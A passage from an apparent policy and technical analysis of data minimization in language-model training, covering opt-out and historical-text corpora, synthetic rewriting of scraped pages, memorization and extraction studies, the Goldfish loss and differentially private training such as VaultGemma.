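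The comparison is more favorable for smaller models. Before post-training, Apertus 1.5 8B averaged 43.5 on factual knowledge and 53.1 on reasoning, math and code. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, averaged 42.1 and 45.5. A developer can therefore respect opt-outs, use only open data and still match a leading small model from two years earlier. The more recent Qwen3.5 9B scored much higher, at 60.1 and 71.9.

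The opt-outs probably explain only a small part of the remaining gap. Fan and colleagues measured a loss of about 2 points on medical questions and almost none elsewhere, although their models had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. The effect of the stricter licensing rules is harder to estimate.

Apertus 1.5 also depends indirectly on data collected under different rules. Some answers in its post-training data come from Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2.5 and other open-weight models. If those models learned from sites that Apertus excludes, some of that knowledge may have reached Apertus through their answers. A regulator should therefore be wary of treating Apertus 1.5 as proof that a developer could reach these scores if every developer followed the same rules.

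### Openly licensed text

The Common Pile, a 2025 collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, takes the licensing rule further. Its developers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both were competitive with Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size trained with similar computing budgets. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used permissively licensed code derived from the Common Pile for Apertus 1.0.

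The Comma models are evidence about copyright more than about privacy. An open license permits copying, but it doesn't mean that the people described in the text consented. A freely licensed encyclopedia contains thousands of biographies of living people, and public-domain government records may name witnesses, patients or employees. To test whether a model needs such information, researchers would have to use a corpus that excludes information about living people.

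### A model trained on text from before 1931

Old text contains little personal data protected by the GDPR, because the regulation does not cover the dead and anyone mentioned in a document from before 1931 would now be at least 95. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before that date, drawn from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the date because works from before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States.

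They also trained a matching model on FineWeb, an ordinary web corpus. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's model page, lists the two models as having the same architecture and training compute. The training text is the only intended difference between them, so they offer a much better comparison than Apertus does.

Levine and colleagues report that talkie performs similarly to its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions are unfair to talkie because they would have made no sense in 1930, such as questions about how a computer works. Removing these questions roughly halved the gap between the models. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the results appear only in charts without exact scores.

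The historical models' largest deficit was in programming. The researchers gave them a few sample Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie wrote a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoder to a minus sign. The web corpus contains code and the historical corpus doesn't, so this deficit doesn't show whether a model needs personal data.

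The result for language understanding is more useful for data minimization. Talkie's old corpus is full of biographies, letters, quarrels and trials, so it contains a great deal about people but almost nothing about living ones. The result therefore suggests that a model can learn ordinary language about as well from accounts of the dead as from accounts of the living, though it doesn't show that a model can do without text about people. A developer could keep stories about people and still avoid most of the personal data that the law protects.

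Bad scanning is the most serious of three problems that complicate the comparison between talkie and its twin. The software that converted printed pages into text garbled many of them. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same material. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Some of talkie's remaining deficit may therefore come from scanning errors, and some from the unusual mix of subjects in old books.

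Modern text also leaked into the corpus through wrongly dated documents and later additions such as editors' introductions. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the final model contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. The corpus is therefore almost, but not entirely, free of living people's data. The leaks could also slightly raise talkie's scores on questions about the modern world.

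Modern models also helped train the chat version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with it that became training examples. This doesn't affect the comparison with the twin if, as the model page suggests, the two models compared were base models without post-training. But the chat version isn't an example of an assistant built without web data, because the Claude models used to train it had learned from the web.

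### Other historical models and their limits

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this dependence. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In post-training, they limited its answers to words from the historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write or select the training examples. They report that the resulting assistants performed about as well as historical models with more modern supervision.

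Luo and colleagues also compared base models on the two ARC tests of school science and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
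| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

On HellaSwag, talkie scores only a point higher than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth its size. Qwen3-4B is far ahead of both, but it had far more training, and the tests include modern subjects. Without a matching model trained on modern text for each historical model, the table can't show how much the choice of training text lowered the historical models' scores.

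*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, includes historical knowledge questions on which talkie's old sources should be an advantage rather than a handicap. The base version of talkie scored 20.3 and the chat version 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 and Kimi K3 94.4. Talkie did best when the test scored the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability, partly because this method rewards period style. The low knowledge scores suggest that talkie's weakness comes largely from its size and limited training, since modern personal data could hardly help with questions about the past.

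The rule C = 6ND puts talkie's training compute at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly 500 times less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but they seem not to have done so by early December. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. A trillion tokens would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter. Training on those tokens four times would be about as useful as training on 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, still only a quarter of what Apertus 1.0 used.

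The supply of old text is much smaller in languages other than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of pre-1918 Polish with 3.1 billion words, perhaps a sixtieth of talkie's English text. A developer that relied on old documents to avoid living people's data would build a model that works far better in English than in Polish. The developer would also have to get modern science, code and current vocabulary from elsewhere.

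### The missing experiment

None of these experiments removes only personal data. The opt-out studies remove whole sites, whether or not they contain personal data. Apertus keeps most names, and talkie leaves out a century of science along with information about living people. No published experiment appears to have trained two frontier-scale models on the same pages, with only living people's personal data edited out for one of them.

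The design that Fan and colleagues used, which takes less compute, could provide part of the answer. A developer would first pretrain its model on the edited pages, then train two copies for the last tenth of the run, one on the edited text and the other on the original. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the extra copy would add 1.5 trillion, a tenth of what a second full run would require. The developer could compare the two copies on reasoning, general knowledge and questions about public figures.

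If the copy with the original text did no better, the developer would struggle to argue that it needed the personal data. If that copy did better, the result would be harder to interpret, because models often gain more from text they see near the end of training, so the experiment could exaggerate the value of the original pages. It could also miss abilities that develop only when a model reads about real people from the start, and testing for those would take a full second run.

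## Whether synthetic text can replace scraped text

A developer can have a language model write training text instead of editing personal details out of scraped pages. The EDPB suggests this synthetic data as a less intrusive alternative to scraping. How much less intrusive it is depends on the model's source material. Some developers have the model rewrite scraped documents, while others have it write new text about a small set of seed sources, such as encyclopedia articles.

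### Rewriting scraped documents

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how a team at Nvidia rewrote part of Common Crawl.

1. They removed duplicates, scored the pages with three classifiers and sorted them into five levels of quality.
2. They cut the pages into segments, because the generator left out more detail when it received long passages.
3. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote the low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors.
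4. The same model turned the high-quality pages into five kinds of text: a Wikipedia-style version, questions and answers, a condensed passage, an extract of the main knowledge and a list of facts.
5. Software discarded incomplete or very short results.

This produced the 1.9 trillion rephrased tokens in the pool that Apple's researchers later filtered with BETR.

Personal data easily survives this procedure because the team told the generator to preserve facts and concrete details such as numbers. If the running club's notice had scored well, the synthetic text might include a question about which illness the club's treasurer has, with the answer "multiple sclerosis". Rewriting also multiplies such facts. The team turned 451 billion tokens of high-quality pages into about 1.5 trillion rewritten tokens, so a model could be trained on six different wordings of Keller's diagnosis after deduplication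 had reduced it to one.

The generator can also add details from its own training data. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was faithful to the originals. A generator trained on another page about Keller might add her age, or it might produce a false one. Either would be personal data, because a false statement about a real person still relates to that person.

Rewriting even gives developers a reason to keep pages that quality filters discard. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on high-quality web text alone gave a score of 11.8 points, and replacing half of that text with rewritten low-quality pages raised it to 13.0. For developers that rewrite their data, a low rating from a quality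 filter is therefore weaker evidence that they can do without a page.

### Generating text from seed sources

*SYNTH* (2025), an announcement by the French company Pleias, describes a dataset that starts from 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. In the main procedure, a model writes a question that an article can answer. A model with access to the article then writes the reasoning and the answer as if it did not have the answer in advance. Random constraints vary the questions and answers, and some pipelines use formal checks or another model to reject bad results. Pleias also generated arithmetic problems from about 3,000 formal exercises, along with editing tasks, stories and conversations.

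The seed articles contain far less personal data than a crawl. They cover vital topics, which include some living public figures but not a small-town chemistry teacher. Her details could enter only through the generator, if it had memorized them. Pleias limits this risk by tying factual statements to an article. Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset, has less protection because its generator wrote textbooks, blog posts and stories on assigned topics largely from memory.

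Generated text may still contain apparent personal data. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports detectable identifiers in 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the synthetic samples it generated from private examples. Many of these may not belong to real people, since models readily invent names and phone numbers. But at those rates, a dataset of a billion samples would contain 5 to 12 million with identifiers, and a developer would have trouble telling invented identifiers from real ones.

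### How well the resulting models perform

The strongest results come from mixing rewritten pages with ordinary web text. For *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI trained models on 60 percent web text and 40 percent synthetic text. The table compares their average accuracy on 14 benchmarks with that of a model trained only on web text.

| Synthetic part of the training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
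|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nvidia's rewritten high-quality pages | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| DatologyAI's rewritten pages | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The largest model trained on DatologyAI's mixture needed 23 billion tokens to match the web-only model's performance after 180 billion. Some of this advantage comes from better source pages, because DatologyAI rewrote a selected part of a filtered dataset, while the web text had received little filtering.

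A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* is more useful for data minimization. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text gave 45.5 percent accuracy, and training on 20 billion tokens without repetition gave 46.2. Combining the 10 billion tokens with rewritten versions of the same pages gave 49.2. A developer might therefore collect half as many pages and still get a better model. However, the rewriting model was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have contributed some of that knowledge. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem for a related test in which a model wrote continuations of web pages.

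The benefit of rewriting is harder to isolate in longer training runs. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from their dataset. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, but its average over ten tests was only half a point higher. In separate runs of 1 trillion tokens, rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suggest that such drops may come from misinformation in the rewritten text.

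Developers already rewrite web text for training at close to frontier scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI prepared the data and generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting selected web pages. There is no matching model without the synthetic text, so the gain from it is unknown.

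Models trained entirely on generated text are much smaller than frontier models. Pleias's larger model has 321 million parameters and trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. According to *SYNTH*, it is the best of its size on MMLU and two other benchmarks, and models with similar or lower scores used 10 to 50 times as much data. Pleias left code out of the training data and concedes that fully synthetic training will not yet build a "gpt-5 at home".

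Niklaus and colleagues got a much less favorable result when they trained their own 1.2-billion-parameter model on Pleias's dataset. It scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for a model trained on the filtered web text of DCLM-Baseline. Their tests may put the dataset at a disadvantage because they have the model complete a text directly, whereas Pleias's data trains it to reason first. Neither result is strong evidence about a frontier model with a hundred times as many parameters.

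### The best share of synthetic text

Controlled studies disagree about how much synthetic text to use. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They found that about 30 percent rewritten text worked best. Models trained on one-third rewritten text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least in larger runs. The 30 percent figure is approximate because their most detailed search tested no proportions between 20 and 50 percent.

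Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text. Their result probably differs from that of Kang and colleagues mainly because the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on text written by people, which favors models trained on a lot of it. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which favor models trained on practice questions, and generators can write those in any quantity. Their synthetic formats raised scores on reading comprehension and school science but lowered them on the commonsense tests HellaSwag and PIQA.

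Whether a developer can drop web text completely depends on the kind of synthetic text. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained only on web pages rewritten as math problems scored 15.2, and one trained on a mixture of those pages and web text scored 15.3. Both scores were better than with DCLM-Baseline. For pages rewritten as tutorials, the scores were 12.3 alone and 14.3 in a mixture. Kang and colleagues found that training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text, and that training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse. Their fitted curves suggest that a high share of synthetic text works less well for larger models, though the researchers did not test this beyond 3 billion parameters.

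A developer that trains mostly on synthetic text may still have collected a lot of personal data, because all of the synthetic text may come from scraped pages, as most of Trinity Large's does. The natural text in the mixture does not have to be about living people. A developer could try combining synthetic text with old books and newspapers like those used to train talkie, but none of these studies tested that combination.

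### How much personal information survives rewriting

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (October 2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, measured what models learn about individuals from rewritten records. They generated 5,000 records of fictional patients, so that no existing model would have been trained on them, and added 100 canaries, which are records planted to detect leaks. Each one described another fictional patient and listed an invented drug, such as Mabsartinib. A model that predicts the drug's name has almost certainly learned it from the planted record. Each canary appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times.

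The researchers fine-tuned two models on several versions of these records. For the plain rewriting, they prompted GPT-5.5 or the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B to paraphrase each record while preserving every medical fact. For the privacy-aware rewriting, they prompted the same models to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible fictional one. They also tested records masked by OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

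They then tried to recover the drug names in two ways. In the first attack, they gave the model the original record up to the drug's name and measured the probability it assigned to that name. In the second, they gave it the patient's name and the drug's first letter and asked which drug the patient took. They also used the first attack to rank the correct name against 6,300 other invented names. The table shows how often the correct name ranked first.

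| Training records | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 73% |
| Masked by Privacy Filter | 87% | 68% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |

Masking barely reduced leakage because the filter removed only identifiers and correctly left drug names in place. Privacy-aware rewriting removed most of the leakage, and models trained on the rewritten text predicted unseen patient records almost as well as those trained on the originals. Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model, came closest to eliminating leakage but reduced capability much more.

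The figures for plain rewriting overstate how well it protects personal data. The attack behind the table began with the wording of the original record, which the model trained on the rewrites had never seen, and this probably explains part of the drop. In one example, GPT-5.5 changed only the layout and phrasing, keeping the patient's name, address, Social Security number, medical history and the invented drug. Plain rewriting may make a model less likely to reproduce a record, but it does not minimize the personal data in the training text.

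In the privacy-aware version of the same record, GPT-5.5 gave the patient a new name, age, address and Social Security number and removed the drug. It kept her miscarriage, obesity and social isolation, which are harder to connect to her without the other details. Qwen3.5-4B also disguised the patient but introduced medical errors. It added an ectopic pregnancy and described an intrauterine device as taken by mouth. A model trained on many such records could learn false medical information.

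Several choices made a difference in these experiments:

- The privacy instruction improved protection with every rewriting model.
- Stronger rewriting models generally protected patients better, although the trained models did not become steadily more capable.
- Letting the rewriting model reason first usually helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help more.
- Summarizing a record before rewriting it brought no consistent improvement.

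Duplicates remain a risk because the rewriting model processes each copy separately and can leave private details in any of them. After privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, the fine-tuned models had almost no chance of reproducing a typical canary. But Qwen3.5-4B-Base would still name the drug from one canary, planted 16 times, in 0.5 percent of attempts. Removing duplicates first would give the rewriting model fewer chances to make this mistake.

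A developer could check rewritten records for leaks without training a model on each version. When Zhao and colleagues asked another model to rate the records' privacy, its ratings correlated strongly with the measured leakage (0.89). Its quality ratings were a poor guide to capability, with a correlation of −0.64.

Good privacy may take much more computation than good training text. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from generators with more than about 1 billion parameters, and used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 450,000 hours. The same amount would take about 14 million hours at the speed they report for an earlier dataset, which was written by a 70-billion-parameter model.

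The privacy results may also not carry over to pretraining. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few thousand records with a fixed layout, each about one patient. A web page may discuss several people and mix private details with facts that a model should learn. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes both the masking filter and the best rewriting model in the study, so replication by another group would be valuable.

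### Whether the collection is avoided or only moved

Rewriting scraped pages can reduce the personal data that reaches the model, but the pages still have to be scraped. Generating text from seeds lets the developer avoid its own crawl. But if the generator was trained on a broad crawl, the personal data collected in that crawl is still in the generator's training data, and the new developer will have no record of the people it came from.

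Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, raised a similar concern about copyright. Pleias had trained earlier models partly on more than 30 billion generated words, and Willison wrote that this could be seen as "a form of copyright laundering" if the generators had learned from unlicensed text. Some methods depend on real text even more directly. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator on the same pretraining dataset it is meant to extend, so the developer needs the real documents first.

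The best reply is that one collection can serve many later models. If ten developers each crawled the web, Keller's notice would be in ten collections, and she would have to object to each developer separately. If nine of them instead used text generated by the tenth developer's model, her notice would be in one collection. The other nine models could learn her diagnosis only if the tenth had memorized it and reproduced it in the generated text.

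This reply is fairly strong for the nine. Each is responsible only for its own processing, and the generator exists whether or not they use it, so using generated text is less intrusive than running a new crawl. But it counts as an alternative under the necessity test only if it is also equally effective, which nobody has shown for a frontier model.

The tenth developer still has to justify its crawl. In the balancing step, it could argue that its model spares people nine other crawls, but only if the other nine developers stop crawling. So far, developers have mostly used generators in addition to scraped pages, as Nvidia and DatologyAI did. A shared generator also goes out of date, so someone has to keep collecting news and new research, though not necessarily club notices.

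The dataset used to train the generator could also be smaller than a frontier developer's crawl. If a generator with about 1 billion parameters is good enough for rewriting, a developer might train one on masked or historical text. The evidence on size is mixed, since Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter generator than with a 3-billion-parameter one. None of these studies tested a generator trained on text with little personal data.

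Loss of diversity may limit how long one collection remains useful. Kang and colleagues found no degradation after one round of training on rewritten text, contrary to some predictions of model collapse, but they did find signs of collapse with generated textbooks. Niklaus and colleagues found a milder problem, with 7,619 of 10,000 math texts from one generator beginning with the same word. Neither team tested what happens when each new generator learns from the previous one's output. Rare details would probably disappear first, which would protect Keller but could also remove information about rare diseases and minority dialects.

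## How training can limit what a model retains about people

A developer can also limit how much of the training text a model retains. Memorization means storing training text in the model's parameters, and extraction means recovering it by prompting. The three main ways to reduce both are removing duplicates, leaving some tokens out of the loss, and training with differential privacy. None of these methods changes what the developer collects. Developers have to use them before or during training, because personal data is hard to delete from a trained model.

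### Minimization or only a safeguard

Whether limiting what a model retains counts as data minimization is unsettled. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the law firm Reed Smith's summary of the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines, groups measures against memorization with filters and opt-out tools as safeguards that make a developer much more likely to pass the balancing test. On this view, these measures reduce the harm from data whose collection the developer must justify separately, so the fact that a model reveals nothing about Maria Keller doesn't show that the developer needed her notice.

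Limiting what a model retains arguably counts as minimization because Article 5 covers every stage of processing, including storing and distributing the model. If the parameters contain personal data, a model that retains less of it reduces the personal data being stored and distributed. But whether they do is disputed. Google's researchers write in the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) that they do not mean a model "contains" a copy of its training data, but that it memorizes attributes of the data and can in certain cases generate it.

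In the balancing test, the EDPB gives developers no extra credit for measures the law already requires, which may include limiting retention if it is part of minimization. Developers therefore have a reason to call limiting retention a voluntary safeguard instead, because a voluntary safeguard can help to justify the scraping.

### How often models reproduce identifiers

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani and colleagues tested six Pythia models trained on The Pile. They found identifiers using the detectors from their count of identifiers in that corpus. These detectors reject matches such as phone numbers with invalid area codes and numbers near the word "ISBN". The researchers checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine identifiers. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens that came before each identifier in The Pile and had it generate the most probable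 token at each step.

The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 percent of the identifiers exactly. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 percent.

| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
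| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The evidence on training time is weaker. The paper's abstract links longer training to more memorization, but the results section describes the largest model's scores as consistent between 70,000 and 143,000 training steps. Those scores measure how closely the output resembles the identifier, so inexact matches also raise them.

This test gives the model a lot of help, because it supplies the words before the email address, which an outsider without the page wouldn't have. A model can also guess some addresses, such as info@ followed by a company's name. But the test covers only formatted identifiers, so it doesn't measure how often a model would complete a sentence about someone's illness. It also doesn't separate identifiers that appear once from those that appear hundreds of times.

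### How one person's data affects another's

Whether someone can extract a person's data from a model also depends on other people's data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted the inserted addresses in its output.

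In one experiment, researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. The model trained on half of them revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. The extra addresses explain only part of this increase, because addresses in the smallest set became more than seven times as easy to extract once the others were added to the training data. The increase was smaller when the model always chose its most probable token.

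Halving the number of addresses cut the number extracted by four-fifths, so masking software that removes most identifiers may also protect some of those it misses.

Removing only a few people's data from a training set can expose other people's data. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses they had extracted and retrained the model, the same prompts revealed new ones. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before no more appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, more than retraining on unchanged data did. The newly exposed addresses had apparently been close to extractable from the start.

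A developer that honors Keller's objection and retrains could therefore expose someone else's address. This risk doesn't justify refusing her request, but the developer should test the new model rather than assume it leaks less about everyone.

The researchers also found addresses that they could not extract just after the model trained on them but could extract after it trained on other text. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. The later text usually shared names with them. When the researchers removed this overlapping text, they could no longer extract all but 10 of 177 addresses. A test after pretraining can therefore miss personal data that post-training makes extractable. These experiments cover only email addresses and fine-tuning, so the size of the effects in a frontier pretraining run is unknown.

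### Removing duplicates

The more often a model trains on a passage, the more likely it is to reproduce it. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured this by planting passages from old books in 83 billion tokens of training text, then prompting the trained models with the first 50 tokens of each passage. They planted 500 passages at each of several frequencies, from 1 to 128 repetitions.

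None of the models reproduced more than 50 tokens word for word from passages they had been trained on fewer than eight times. After 32 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 46 of the 500 passages verbatim for 8,000 tokens. After 128, it did so for 248, about half. A 1-billion-parameter model reproduced only one passage at length after 128 repetitions, for 7,000 tokens.

Deduplication should therefore prevent most long recitations, and it usually doesn't reduce capability, since a model learns little from repeated pages. But training on the remaining text several times would undo some of this benefit. Four passes would still keep a unique page below the eight exposures in this experiment, unless the developer repeats its best sources more often than the rest.

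Eight repetitions is not a safe limit for personal data, however. The larger model memorized passages after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones, and frontier models are much larger. An email address or a diagnosis is also far shorter than 50 tokens, and Borkar and colleagues extracted addresses that appeared only once in their training text. Deduplication also doesn't remove facts that are repeated in different words. If three local newspapers each wrote their own account of Keller's illness, all three articles would stay.

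Xu and colleagues also found that models recite a passage most readily when it appeared during training at the start of the context window, the stretch of text a model processes at once. Moving sensitive passages deeper into the window made them much harder to extract without harming general performance. To use this method, a developer would first have to know which passages are sensitive.

### The Goldfish loss

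The developers of Apertus used a version of the Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the calculation:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ G_i log P(x_i | x_<i)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to token x_i after reading the tokens before it. G_i is 0 for tokens the developer leaves out and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens for which G_i is 1. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context, but it is not trained to predict them. When it later generates text from the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and a wrong guess can make the text that follows differ from the original.

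The gaps must be in the same places in every copy, or the model could learn from one copy what is missing from another. The software therefore chooses them by hashing the preceding 50 tokens, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input.

Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which the Goldfish loss excluded about 0.3 trillion as prediction targets. If those tokens were missing entirely, the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues would predict an increase in loss of only about 0.0005. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that their calibration experiments found no harm to performance at this rate of exclusion, but they did not train a full-size Apertus without the Goldfish loss for comparison.

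They tested the finished models on book passages planted up to 128 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 70-billion-parameter model's output overlapped with the true continuation by 0.188 for the most repeated passages and 0.178 for passages it had never seen. Some outputs were repetitive, which could lower the score artificially, but the overlap stayed just as low when they sampled more varied text. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the ordinary loss, recited half of its passages that were planted 128 times.

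The method failed for 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Websites publish these with different line breaks, and changing a single token alters the hash, which moves the gaps. A private person whose story many websites copied could be exposed in the same way.

Short facts are a bigger problem for data minimization. If each token has a 2 percent chance of being left out, the probability that a text of n tokens is missing at least one is 1 − 0.98^n, which is lower for shorter texts.

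| Text | Tokens | Chance of at least one gap |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 3 | 6% |
| A short notice | 50 | 64% |
| A long article | 500 | More than 99.9% |

The Goldfish loss would probably stop a model from reciting a long article about Keller, but the model would usually still train on every token of her diagnosis. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, focuses on exact wording and treats retained knowledge separately.

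### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whether the record is a long article or a single fact. The definition, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible results,

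P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains the running club's notice and D′ doesn't. If ε and δ were both zero, the notice would have no effect on the model. With ε = 2, the notice can make any result at most e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure that the notice was in the training data could then become at most 88 percent sure by studying the model.

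Developers usually achieve this with a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that example, and the program averages the gradients over a batch. DP-SGD adds two steps to this process.

1. Clipping: the program shrinks any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C to length C.
2. Noise: it adds random numbers with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients, then divides by the batch size.

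An unfamiliar name next to a rare disease tends to produce a large gradient, because the model predicts the text badly. Clipping the gradient limits that example to the same maximum influence as any other, and adding noise obscures the influence that remains. *LLM-CEG* (2026) points out that both steps change the gradients and leave the dataset as it was.

Common patterns survive the noise because many gradients point in the same direction. For VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, Google used batches of about 518,000 text sequences and set σ to about 0.61. One sequence could contribute at most 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise, while a thousand sequences with the same pattern could together contribute up to 1,600 times that standard deviation.

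### What privacy cost VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma on the 13-trillion-token dataset it had used for Gemma 2, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^-10. To dilute the noise, it used batches of about 530 million tokens, compared with 20 million for K2-Horizon, described earlier. In 100,000 updates, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data. By the rule C = 6ND, that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than 2,000 times the amount recommended under the 20-token rule for a model of this size.

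The model still scored well below Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare the model's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its largest drop from Gemma 3 in the table is on TriviaQA, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rare information. But Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

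The loss of facts also leads to more false statements, because a private model can make up facts in place of those it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1 percent, although both Google models had probably trained on these articles and GPT-2 XL had not.

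Ramesh and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, the models learned none of them, even after 900 exposures. This result does not extend to VaultGemma, which has a smaller ε but still answers some trivia questions, probably because its huge batches reduce the effect of the noise.

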